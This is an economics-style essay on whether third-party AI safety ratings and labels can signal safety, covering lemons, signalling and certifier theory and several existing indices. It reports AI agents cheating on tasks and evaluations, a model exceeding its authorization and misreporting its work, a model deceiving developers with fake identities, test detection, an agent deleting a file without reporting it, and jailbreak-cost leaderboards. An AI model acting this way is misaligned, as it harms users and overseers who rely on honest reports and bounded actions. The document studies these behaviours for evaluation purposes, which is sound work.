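# Can third-party AI safety ratings and labels send a credible market signal?

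## What AI safety ratings and labels are, and what a credible signal would do

An AI safety rating is a published score, grade or rank that an outside body gives to an AI developer (a company that builds AI models) or one of its models, whether or not the developer asked for it. A label is a pass mark or certificate that a developer applies for and may then display. Safety here covers many kinds of risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how outsiders could check the most advanced developers, lists false medical information and buggy code, the use of models for cyberattacks, and theft of or tampering with sensitive data. Some raters also consider whether people could lose control of very capable systems.

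The people who buy, fund, insure or regulate AI can check very little about its safety themselves, and ratings and labels are meant to give them that information. A rating or label is a credible signal if safe developers find it worth obtaining and unsafe ones do not. A buyer who sees it then has good reason to think the developer is more likely to be safe.

### The kinds of rating and label

Outside bodies assess safety in four main ways. One is the company scorecard, which grades the developer as an organisation. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They reflect governance and published policies as well as test results, so they do not certify how safely any particular model performs, as eWeek noted in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+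 in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

A model test evaluates the product. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran an automated monitor over records of model evaluations and counted how often the models cheated. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats the counts as lower bounds.

A certificate typically attests that a company has certain procedures in place. One example is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Readers can easily infer too much from a certificate, because a developer with orderly procedures can still have a model that does badly in tests.

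In an audit with inside access, the auditor sees much of what employees see. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The auditor then writes a report without a grade, and the public may see only part of the reasoning. METR could freely share the highest-level conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

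### Why a buyer cannot see how safe a model is

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can judge a shirt before paying for it (a search good) and a restaurant meal after eating it (an experience good). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even afterwards. Car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, begin with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, but a driver who knows little about cars still cannot tell whether it needed replacing.

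*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) applies the idea to AI services. Before buying, a customer can see the price, the rough speed, the interface and perhaps a few benchmark claims. Using the service does not reveal much more, because a fluent answer may contain invented citations, a program may fail only in rare cases, and bad legal or medical advice may persuade a non-expert.

Severe risks are harder for customers to judge than everyday reliability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious incident in a given year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, but it still has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without a serious incident, compared with 99.99% for the second. Customers can therefore learn almost nothing about which model they bought from even several years without an incident. The harm may also fall on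 people other than the customer. A company that uses a model to draft contracts may never learn that somebody else used the same model to break into a hospital's network.

Outside experts do better, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Apollo Research, which tests models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining a finished model shortly before release misses too much. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Many of these risks depend on the controls and procedures around the model as much as on the model itself. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which is known as evaluation awareness.

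Anthropic says that it cannot publish all the evidence, because some would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many details should stay confidential, and adds that interpreting them takes expert judgment. The most useful evidence therefore stays with the developer, which has the strongest interest in a favourable reading of it.

### The market for lemons

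Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed what can happen when sellers know the quality of a good and buyers do not. His example is used cars, where the bad ones are called "lemons". Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at a single price, p.

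1. At price p, an owner sells only if the car is worth no more than p to that owner.
2. The cars on offer therefore range in quality from 0 to p, with an average of p/2.
3. To a buyer the average car is worth 3/2 × p/2, or three quarters of p, which is less than the price.

At a price of 1, for instance, the average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and a buyer values the average car at about 0.56. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than they would have to pay, so nobody trades. If both sides could see quality, trade would create an average gain of half a unit per car. Sellers of bad cars therefore do more damage than the amount they cheat their customers out of, because they also drive out honest trade.

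The same process occurs in insurance, where buyers know more about their own risk than sellers do. As premiums rise, the healthiest customers drop out, and the insurer has to raise premiums again to cover the less healthy customers who remain. This is adverse selection, the tendency of worse types to enter or stay in a market more than better ones when the other side cannot tell them apart.

The market for AI has not collapsed. Buyers can see much of what they are paying for, such as speed and price, and only part of the quality is hidden. A developer also chooses how much to spend on safety, whereas a used car's quality is already fixed when its owner sells it. The more likely result is an active market in which developers spend too little on the quality that buyers cannot see. Akerlof's explanation is that when buyers judge sellers by their average quality, the returns to good quality go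 mainly to the whole group of sellers. Suppose nine developers look alike to buyers, and one makes its model worth 9 dollars more to each customer. The average rises by 1 dollar, so all nine can charge 1 dollar more. If the improvement costs 2 dollars per customer, the developer loses money on it, even though customers would have paid for it.

Real buyers may not discount for uncertain quality as carefully as the theory assumes. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants could hand over decisions to AI systems chosen from a pool that contained some bad ones. Without any information on quality, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. In both cases, good systems gained little from being good. An accuracy score for each system helped people avoid bad ones, enough to offset a doubling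 of the number of bad systems. Users in this simulated market had an advantage over real buyers because they found out how good a system was after using it.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, licensing and certification as market remedies for hidden quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but it works only if the buyer can prove the fault and the seller can pay, and neither is certain when the harm is very large. A brand name works because disappointed customers do not buy again, but with a credence quality, customers cannot tell that something went wrong. Buyers must therefore rely more on certification and other outside checks, which work only if the certifier is itself credible. In Akerlof's example, when employers do not trust a school's grades, its able students suffer too.

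A bad mark can also do harm. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues this about the CE mark, which is supposed to show that a product meets the security requirements of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. If AI agents can break into products faster than the certification process assumes, a product keeps the mark even though it is no longer secure. The paper calls such a signal "worse than none" because it shifts risk to the buyers least able to see it, while the manufacturer has met its duty on paper. The mark does this harm only to the extent that buyers rely on it, but a label nobody relies on has no value as a signal either.

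### Who would read the signal

Business buyers are the most obvious audience for safety ratings and labels, since they compare suppliers and have to answer for their choice. Consumers have less time and expertise. Investors want to know which developers are likely to face costly incidents, and insurers have to price that risk even though applicants know more about it. Researchers and engineers looking for a job may care whether an employer's safety claims are true.

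Governments can use outside assessments instead of doing their own inspections. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers that report to federal overseers (LawAI, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*).

These readers need different information, so one letter grade is unlikely to serve them all. An insurer needs the probability and size of a claim, a hospital needs to know how a system behaves with its own patients, and a government worries about harm to people who never bought the system. Not every rater counts on customers paying more. The Future of Life Institute says its index makes safety practices visible and comparable to create "reputational pressure", which could influence a developer's managers and staff even if sales stayed the same.

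### The case for certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper by Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), argues that a developer that pays for safety teams, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and compliance cannot command a premium for them, because consumers do not know about the work and investors cannot tell it from imitation. Buyers hear the same marketing language from every developer and discount all of it equally. As a result, the paper says, safety remains a cost and firms do little more than the legal minimum.

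They argue that voluntary disclosure does not solve this. A developer that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors information they can use against it, while a rival that says little avoids that risk. Outsiders have not verified the disclosures, so they earn only limited trust. There is no independent body that checks the evidence, much of which leading developers already produce, and turns it into a mark that outsiders can compare.

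The paper's main precedent is SOC 2, a voluntary auditing standard for how securely service companies handle customer data. Large customers began to demand it from their suppliers, and it became nearly compulsory without any law. AI has no equivalent yet. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments for governing AI and rated only one, the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label, as strong on market signalling. They gave ISO/IEC 42001 no credit for market signalling. They would also like certificates to show that a system does some good, which is a higher bar than safety and is not necessary for the market argument.

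The evidence that safety earns no premium is mostly theory, plus a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey suggests that investors feel unable to judge safety. It cannot show that they would pay more for safety if they could judge it, and the sample is small.

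Buyers may not care enough about safety certification, since price, convenience, speed and brand drive many decisions. One proposed remedy is to build certification into procurement rules, investors' checks and insurance pricing. Zhang and colleagues show that buyers may also care but not understand the certificate. In their model, a more reliable AI service is also slower, and only some users can interpret a truthful certificate. Suppose the extra reliability adds 10 to the service's value for a user, the delay takes away 3, and one user in five understands the certificate. On average, users then value the more reliable service at 1 less than the other (0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1), although it is really worth 7 more. Under some conditions, every firm in the model offers low quality even though the certificates are truthful and customers and firms together would gain if one firm offered high quality.

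### What the case takes for granted

For a rating or label to reward safe developers in the way its advocates hope, six premises have to hold, at least roughly.

1. The test separates safe developers from unsafe ones. If both can pass at about the same cost, they end up with the same mark (economists call this pooling), and the mark tells a buyer nothing.
2. The score tracks safety. A demanding test can still measure the wrong thing, for instance how well a company documents its procedures.
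3. Raters agree enough for readers to use them. A buyer who finds the same developer near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of another has to work out which rater to believe, and that may take as much expertise as judging the developer directly.
4. Raters are honest. Many of them need money, access or goodwill from the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient.
5. Unsafe developers do not crowd in or imitate. A developer with a poor record may want a reassuring label more than anyone, and it can copy the outward signs of safety if those are cheap.
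6. Readers reward the result. Somebody has to buy, invest, insure, regulate or choose an employer differently because of the mark, and by enough to cover what the safety cost.

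## When a label separates safe developers from unsafe ones

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to show how a mark can sort people whom nobody can inspect directly. In his example, employers would pay an able worker 2 and a less able worker 1 if they could tell them apart. A year of schooling costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1, because the able worker finds studying easier. The schooling teaches nothing useful, so it can only work as a signal.

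If employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else, the able worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1, and enrols. The less able worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, and doesn't enrol. Employers find that the workers with the schooling are the able ones, so they keep paying them more. Any requirement between one and two years separates the two groups in this way. With less than one year everybody enrols, and with more than two years nobody does.

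Under Spence's condition, a label separates safe developers from unsafe ones only if it costs unsafe developers more than it is worth to them, and safe developers less than it is worth to them. A high cost alone is not enough. In Spence's example, workers use schooling to signal their ability to employers. If a year of schooling cost more and less able workers the same, both would enrol or neither would, whatever employers required.

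### A test that makes mistakes

A safe developer and an unsafe one may pay about the same to apply for a safety label, in fees, staff time and paperwork. The difference between them has to come from the test, which the unsafe developer is less likely to pass. Leaving aside other motives, a developer applies if

pass probability × premium > cost of applying

where the premium is the extra money the developer earns from having the label. Separation, in which safe and unsafe developers end up with different marks, requires this to be true for safe developers and false for unsafe ones.

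In an invented example, safe developers pass the test 90% of the time and unsafe ones pass 20% of the time, which is the test's false-pass rate. Applying costs 5, whether or not the developer passes.

| Developer | Pass rate | Expected gain if the premium is 10 | Expected gain if the premium is 30 | Cost of applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 9 | 27 | 5 |
| Unsafe | 20% | 2 | 6 | 5 |

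At a premium of 10, safe developers can expect to receive 9 from applying, which costs 5, so they apply. Unsafe developers can expect only 2, so they do not. Every labelled developer is therefore safe, even though the test would pass one in five unsafe developers if they applied.

A developer that kept applying until it passed would spend about 5.6 on average if it was safe (5 / 0.9) and 25 if it was unsafe (5 / 0.2). As in Spence's model, the label costs unsafe developers more, and it separates the two types as long as the premium lies between those figures.

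### How success attracts imitators

If the premium rises to 30, perhaps because large customers have started to demand the label from their suppliers, unsafe developers apply too, because applying costs them 5 and brings an expected return of 6. If 30 developers in every 100 are safe, 27 of those 30 pass, and so do 14 of the 70 unsafe ones. The probability that a labelled developer is safe is therefore 27/41, or about 66%.

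The label is still useful to buyers, who would otherwise have to assume that a developer has a 30% chance of being safe. But a third of the labelled developers are now unsafe, whereas none were when the label was worth less.

The premium depends on what buyers believe. Suppose they would pay 50 more for a model they knew to be safe than for one they knew to be unsafe. If only safe developers apply, all labelled developers are safe, compared with about 4% of unlabelled ones (the 3 safe developers that failed, out of 73 without a label). A labelled developer is then 96 percentage points more likely to be safe, so buyers will pay about 48 more for its model. At that premium, unsafe developers apply too. Once they all apply, 66% of labelled developers and 5% of unlabelled ones are safe, and the premium falls to about 30. That is still above 25, so the unsafe developers keep applying.

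If buyers would pay only 30 more for safety, the premium starts at about 29 and falls to 25 once about a quarter of the unsafe developers have applied. The remaining unsafe developers then gain nothing by applying, and about 88% of labelled developers are safe. If buyers would pay 10 more, no unsafe developer applies. An unsafe developer can therefore earn more by imitating a safe one when buyers care more about safety, which is what advocates of labels want buyers to do.

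A rater can respond by making its test more accurate. At a premium of 30, unsafe developers don't seek the label if the false-pass rate is below one in six (5/30). If the label gave access to government contracts and was worth 300, the rate would have to be below one in 60 (5/300). Raters would struggle to show that a test for rare and severe risks is that accurate, because they have few known cases to check it against.

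In theory, raising the fee to anywhere between 6 and 27 also restores separation at a premium of 30. But safe developers pay the fee too, and small ones may drop out. A developer with few customers might gain only 5 from the label, so even if it were safe, it would not pay 5 for a 90% chance of getting it. A large unsafe developer that stood to gain 30 would apply at that fee. The label could then track size better than safety, so the condition has to hold for the developers actually in the market, not only for an average one.

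Publishing failures is a cheaper remedy. If a public failure costs a developer 2, an unsafe developer expects to lose 0.6 by applying (6 − 5 − 0.8 × 2), while a safe one is only 0.2 worse off than before. Publication also deters developers from quietly retaking the test. An unsafe developer with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries, if the test's errors are independent.

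### When buyers treat silence as bad news

In the example, buyers think worse of a developer that has no label. Economists have extended this reasoning to argue that buyers' suspicion can force almost every seller to reveal its quality, even if no law requires it. Asseyer and Weksler, who study how certification affects disclosure, credit this "unraveling" argument to papers by Viscusi, Grossman and Hart, Grossman, and Milgrom, published between 1978 and 1981.

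Suppose each developer has a safety score, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer can prove its score for free.

1. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that every developer has the average score of 50.
2. Developers above 50 gain by publishing, so they do.
3. The silent developers now average 25, and buyers revise their view of them accordingly. Developers above 25 therefore publish too.
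4. The average among the silent developers halves again, and so on, until only the very worst have nothing to gain from publishing.

The argument holds only if publishing a score is free. When it isn't, those with low scores stay silent, as *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows. If the cost is measured in points of score, a developer with a score of x gets x minus the cost by publishing. If it is the best of the silent developers, staying silent earns it their average, which is x/2. It therefore does better by publishing only if x is more than twice the cost. At a cost of 20 points, everyone below 40 stays silent, and at 50 points nobody publishes. For an AI developer, this cost includes the legal and competitive risks of disclosure, which could easily exceed the fee for a test.

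Buyers also have to know that the developer has a score to publish. In the worked example with a premium of 10, only 4% of developers without a label are safe, so buyers are right to be suspicious of them. But if half the safe developers have never heard of the label or are too small to bother with it, 19% of the unlabelled ones are safe, and an unsafe developer can pass for one that never took the test. The second case describes a new label better, which is one reason a label may have little effect in its first years.

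Finally, buyers have to notice when information is missing. Erlei and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that unravelling is often incomplete because sellers disclose selectively, bury or delay bad news, or make the information hard to understand. Voluntary nutrition labels tended to appear on good products and were often missing from bad ones, whereas mandatory labels shifted demand by making the bad attributes visible. Erlei and colleagues expect similar problems with AI, where a supplier can advertise its favourable benchmarks and say less about its safety risks.

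Selective disclosure is harder to detect than silence. A developer that publishes eight good test results and withholds two bad ones looks open, and a buyer who has never heard of the other two tests has no reason to ask about them. A label based on a fixed set of tests has an advantage over voluntary disclosure, even when both rest on the same evidence, because the developer can't choose which results to leave out.

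### Why a monopoly rater may reveal almost nothing

A rater that charges for its label must decide how much to reveal, and the most profitable amount can be very small. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a class of markets, a rater with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. It can still take a large share of the gains from trade. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's summary of the result, every seller passes except the very worst type.

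The evenly spread scores show why this pays. Assume that buyers pay 1 for each point of expected score, and compare two policies.

If the rater publishes exact scores, only developers with scores above twice the fee apply, for the reason given above. The rater earns the most by charging 25. Half the developers pay this fee, so the rater earns an average of 12.5 per developer in the market.

If the rater gives a pass to almost everyone, buyers value a developer with a pass at about 50 and one without a pass at close to 0. Each developer will pay nearly 50 to avoid being taken for one of the worst. The rater earns about four times as much as before, and buyers know no more than they would without it. The developers are much worse off, because without the rater they could all sell at 50 and pay no fee.

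Nobody in this example has lied, and the label means what the rater says it means, so a rater's honesty is not enough to show that its label is informative. A buyer also needs to know how many applicants fail. A pass rate close to 100% could mean that unsafe developers see no point in applying, as in the worked example at a premium of 10, or that almost any developer can meet the standard. To tell which, a buyer has to find out what the test requires.

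Lizzeri's result fits AI imperfectly because it takes quality as given. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that the result changes when producers choose how much to invest in quality, since they have no incentive to invest unless the rater reveals something. If every developer passes whatever it does, none will spend money on safety to get the label. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) studies a seller that chooses its quality, and finds that a rater raises quality, though not to the level the seller would choose if buyers could see it directly. Several policies serve the rater equally well, from full disclosure to partial and noisy disclosure. AI developers choose how much to spend on safety, so this model is probably the better guide. It suggests that a profit-seeking rater would lead developers to improve safety, but by less than if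 buyers could see how safe their systems were.

Lizzeri showed that competition between raters can also change the result, and can lead to full revelation. Under a label that nearly everyone has, a developer with a score of 95 sells at the same price as one with a score of 30. A second rater can attract the developers above 90 by offering to publish their exact scores. The average among the remaining developers then drops to 45, which gives the best of them a reason to leave, and the unravelling argument applies again.

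Raters with different pass marks can have a similar effect. Harbaugh and Rasmusen describe a model by Lerner and Tirole in which many raters each set their own standard. Every firm chooses the hardest standard it can meet, so buyers can infer its quality from its label. This only works if buyers know how hard each standard is. Few buyers will know that when the market has a handful of unfamiliar AI labels, and competition may then reward the rater that passes developers most easily.

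### When a pass mark informs better than a score

Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that even a rater that wants only to inform the public has reason to withhold some detail if developers must apply and pay to be rated. Under exact scoring, a middling developer gains little from paying for a middling score, so it doesn't apply. Under a pass mark, it shares a label with better developers and is more willing to apply. Buyers therefore get some information about more developers, though less about each one that applies.

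If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the cost equals 40 points, their formulas give the results below. The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between a developer's true score and the buyers' estimate of it.

| What the rater publishes | Who applies | Buyers' typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 29 points |
| Exact scores | 80 and above | 21 points |
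| A pass at 50 | 50 and above | 14 points |
| A pass at 40, with exact scores from 80 | 40 and above | 10 points |

The last scheme resembles a degree with honours, and it is the most informative of the four. A plain pass at 50 is more informative than exact scores only if applying costs more than about 31 points. Below that cost, enough developers apply to make exact scores more informative. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also proved that, for a single test that costs something to take, the most informative scheme is always either a simple pass mark or a pass with honours, never exact scores for every applicant.

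Existing labels fit this pattern. One study of 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries found only 5 with exact grades or more than a few levels. All 5 of the comparable mandatory labels had fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the figures. The study notes that governments may choose to make labels mandatory where quality is easier to measure, which could explain part of the difference.

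For AI, this is a reason to use pass marks on labels that developers apply for, and to avoid them on ratings made without the developer's cooperation. A rater that works from public documents and its own tests does not need to persuade developers to take part, so it does not have that reason to make its scores less detailed. Letter grades can make sense when buyers already think better of some developers than of others. A well-regarded developer gains nothing from a B that confirms its reputation, but a B might be well worth the cost to a developer with a poor reputation.

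Several features of AI safety weaken the case for a pass mark. Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that the rater measures quality perfectly, so no developer in their model passes by mistake. They also treat quality as fixed. In practice, if the pass mark is 50, a developer at 49 has a strong reason to reach it by any means available, and one at 75 has no reason to improve.

More seriously, their quality measure is a single number, and they say the model does not suit cases such as hazardous chemicals, where failing on one attribute means failing overall. Severe AI risks are often like that. Excellent privacy practices do not make up for a model that helps someone build a weapon. A label for such risks would need a separate minimum for each one, and a developer would have to meet them all.

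### Certificates and costly acts

A developer can also try to show that it is safe by giving something up. Spence's condition still applies, so the sacrifice has to be worth making for a safe developer but not for an unsafe one. With no outside test, the difference in cost has to come from the sacrifice itself rather than from pass rates.

OpenAI did something of this kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work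 to users. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model had done worse than its predecessor on both.

OpenAI ran the tests, decided what counted as good enough and announced the result itself, so its decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was not a certificate. Outsiders have to judge the decision by what OpenAI gave up. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that it came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI also said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so although it lost time and some goodwill, it kept much of what it had invested.

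Shelving a model distinguishes a safe developer from an unsafe one only if a developer that cared little about safety would have released it. Suppose shelving the model loses 40 in sales and earns a reputation for caution worth 30. A developer that considers only those two figures releases the model, because shelving it would mean a net loss of 10. A developer that also expects the release to cause 20 worth of harm, and either cares about that harm or expects to pay for it, shelves the model, because the reputation and the avoided harm are together worth 50.

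Shelving the model could easily cost less, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is a poor product as well as a risky one. If customers would have disliked it, the lost sales might be only 25, and both developers would then shelve it. Paying customers would notice the faults that Jain described, so OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons for its decision. Holding back a model that customers would have loved, because of a danger to other people, would be much stronger evidence.

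The size of the reputational reward matters for the same reason. Jackson expected some people to call the announcement a stunt to excite investors, and replied that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. If Jackson is right, the reward was small, which makes the decision more credible. A market that admires developers more for holding models back can learn less when one of them does so, because the admiration attracts imitators, as a successful label does.

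Even a sincere decision gives buyers mixed evidence. It suggests that OpenAI is willing to stop a release, but also that its methods had produced a model more deceptive than the last one. A developer whose models all behaved well could not send this signal. Outsiders also can't tell what threshold OpenAI uses, because they don't know which released models came close to it. Jackson notes that the UK AI Security Institute had just reported on GPT-6 Astra, the model already on the market. The institute found that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and in some cases created fake identities to deceive software developers. It also found that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

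Delays to a company's internal work are even harder to interpret. OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026, while Anthropic maintained that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). Both decisions may have been expensive. But only the developer knows what its schedule would otherwise have been, and one that was already running late for engineering reasons could call the delay a safety measure without giving anything up. An outside evaluator with access to the company's plans and test results could check the company's explanation, which would make the delay more like a certificate.

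In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI proposed limits that all leading developers would share. One of its arguments, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), is that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Shared limits would reduce that disadvantage and could make caution much more common. But buyers would learn less from a developer's caution, because every developer would have to stop at the same point. To find out which developers had met the conditions for going further, buyers would again need a test that unsafe developers are likely to fail.

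## What today's AI safety ratings measure

A test can only screen out unsafe developers if its result depends on safety. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the safety it claims to measure. A score can be consistent without being valid. Two inspectors who count the fire extinguishers in a building will nearly always agree, but their count is a poor guide to the fire risk if the builder used flammable cladding.

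Some AI safety raters review a developer's promises, some check its disclosures, some test its models, and some inspect how it manages its work. But buyers mostly want to know how likely the developer's models are to cause harm, and each kind of evidence bears on that differently.

### Promises on paper

SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, scores AI developers' safety frameworks, which are their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it is willing to accept, for instance as a number of deaths from biological or chemical misuse.

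A company's framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for a decent treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria have different weights, but the four areas they cover (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) count equally. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 51%.

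The researchers published their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can find the passage and judge it again. Few raters make their work so easy to check. But a reader can only check the score against the document, and the researchers admit that a company with weak practices and clear paperwork can outscore one with strong practices and little paperwork. They also give credit for having a process, even a poor one, so a company earns points for setting a danger threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model.

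Companies also break their promises and rewrite them. xAI committed to sharing test results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of cyberattack skills, and the final framework left them out. The Anthropic policy that earned 34% dates from May 2025, and Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that by July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. SaferAI updated its ratings that month and will have to keep updating them as companies change their promises.

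A written promise is a weak signal under Spence's condition because an unsafe developer can write one as easily as a safe one. Penalties could strengthen the signal. California's SB 53, which covers the largest AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, so a promise becomes more expensive for a company that doesn't mean to keep it. But that is a small sum for the biggest developers, and the threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less or write more vaguely.

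### Openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main model. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

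Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average first score was about 31, and two people who each gave out points at random at that rate would agree on about 57% of indicators by chance. The actual agreement is still good, and it suggests that a different pair of scorers would have produced similar results.

The companies then had a chance to respond, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. These gains are real, because a company that supplies a missing fact has become more transparent. But they also mean the final score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

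The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two averages can't show how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less, because the scoring also changed. The team replaced more than half of the indicators, made several stricter, kept only nine unchanged and scored a different set of companies. It presents the fall as a decline in transparency, and some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer discloses its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions.

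The index measures openness well, but openness is only indirectly related to safety. Companies earn points for disclosing their water use, their organisation chart and the cost of building the model. A developer would earn the same point on the risk evaluation indicator whether it published alarming or reassuring results. Disclosure helps mainly by letting other people check, but the index found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with test questions. This matters for every test of a model, because without that information outsiders cannot tell whether a model did well because it behaves well or because it had already seen the answers.

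### Behaviour under test

Model tests relate more directly to harm because they record what a model does. The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way around a model's safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives estimates for four models, ranging from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on every model and found no reusable method that worked on the two models with the highest estimates.

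A low price on FAR.AI's leaderboard is a good reason to distrust a model's safeguards, but a high price is a weaker reason to trust them. A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, while an unsuccessful one leaves open the possibility that somebody else knows a better attack. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and the evidence supports this. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and its prices assume an attacker who uses its tools and makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many ways past the safeguards.

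An agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) can do damage even when nobody is misusing it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage, which deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

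The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences could be. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide which situations an agent cheats in. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would an agent that cheated 4% of the time in all of them. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario could expect the first agent to cheat far more than 4% of the time.

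Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating. In its own study, UK AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It compared its automated monitor with examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. Readers can use such an estimate to correct the reported rate. For example, if a monitor catches 80% of the cheating and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 8% means a true rate of 10%.

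AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades everyday chatbots from Poor to Excellent by how often they respond unacceptably to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. Most of the grades are relative to reference models, so "Good" means roughly as good as those models, which may not be good enough for a particular buyer. The original version also sent only one prompt at a time, whereas real users can get unacceptable responses by persisting through a long conversation.

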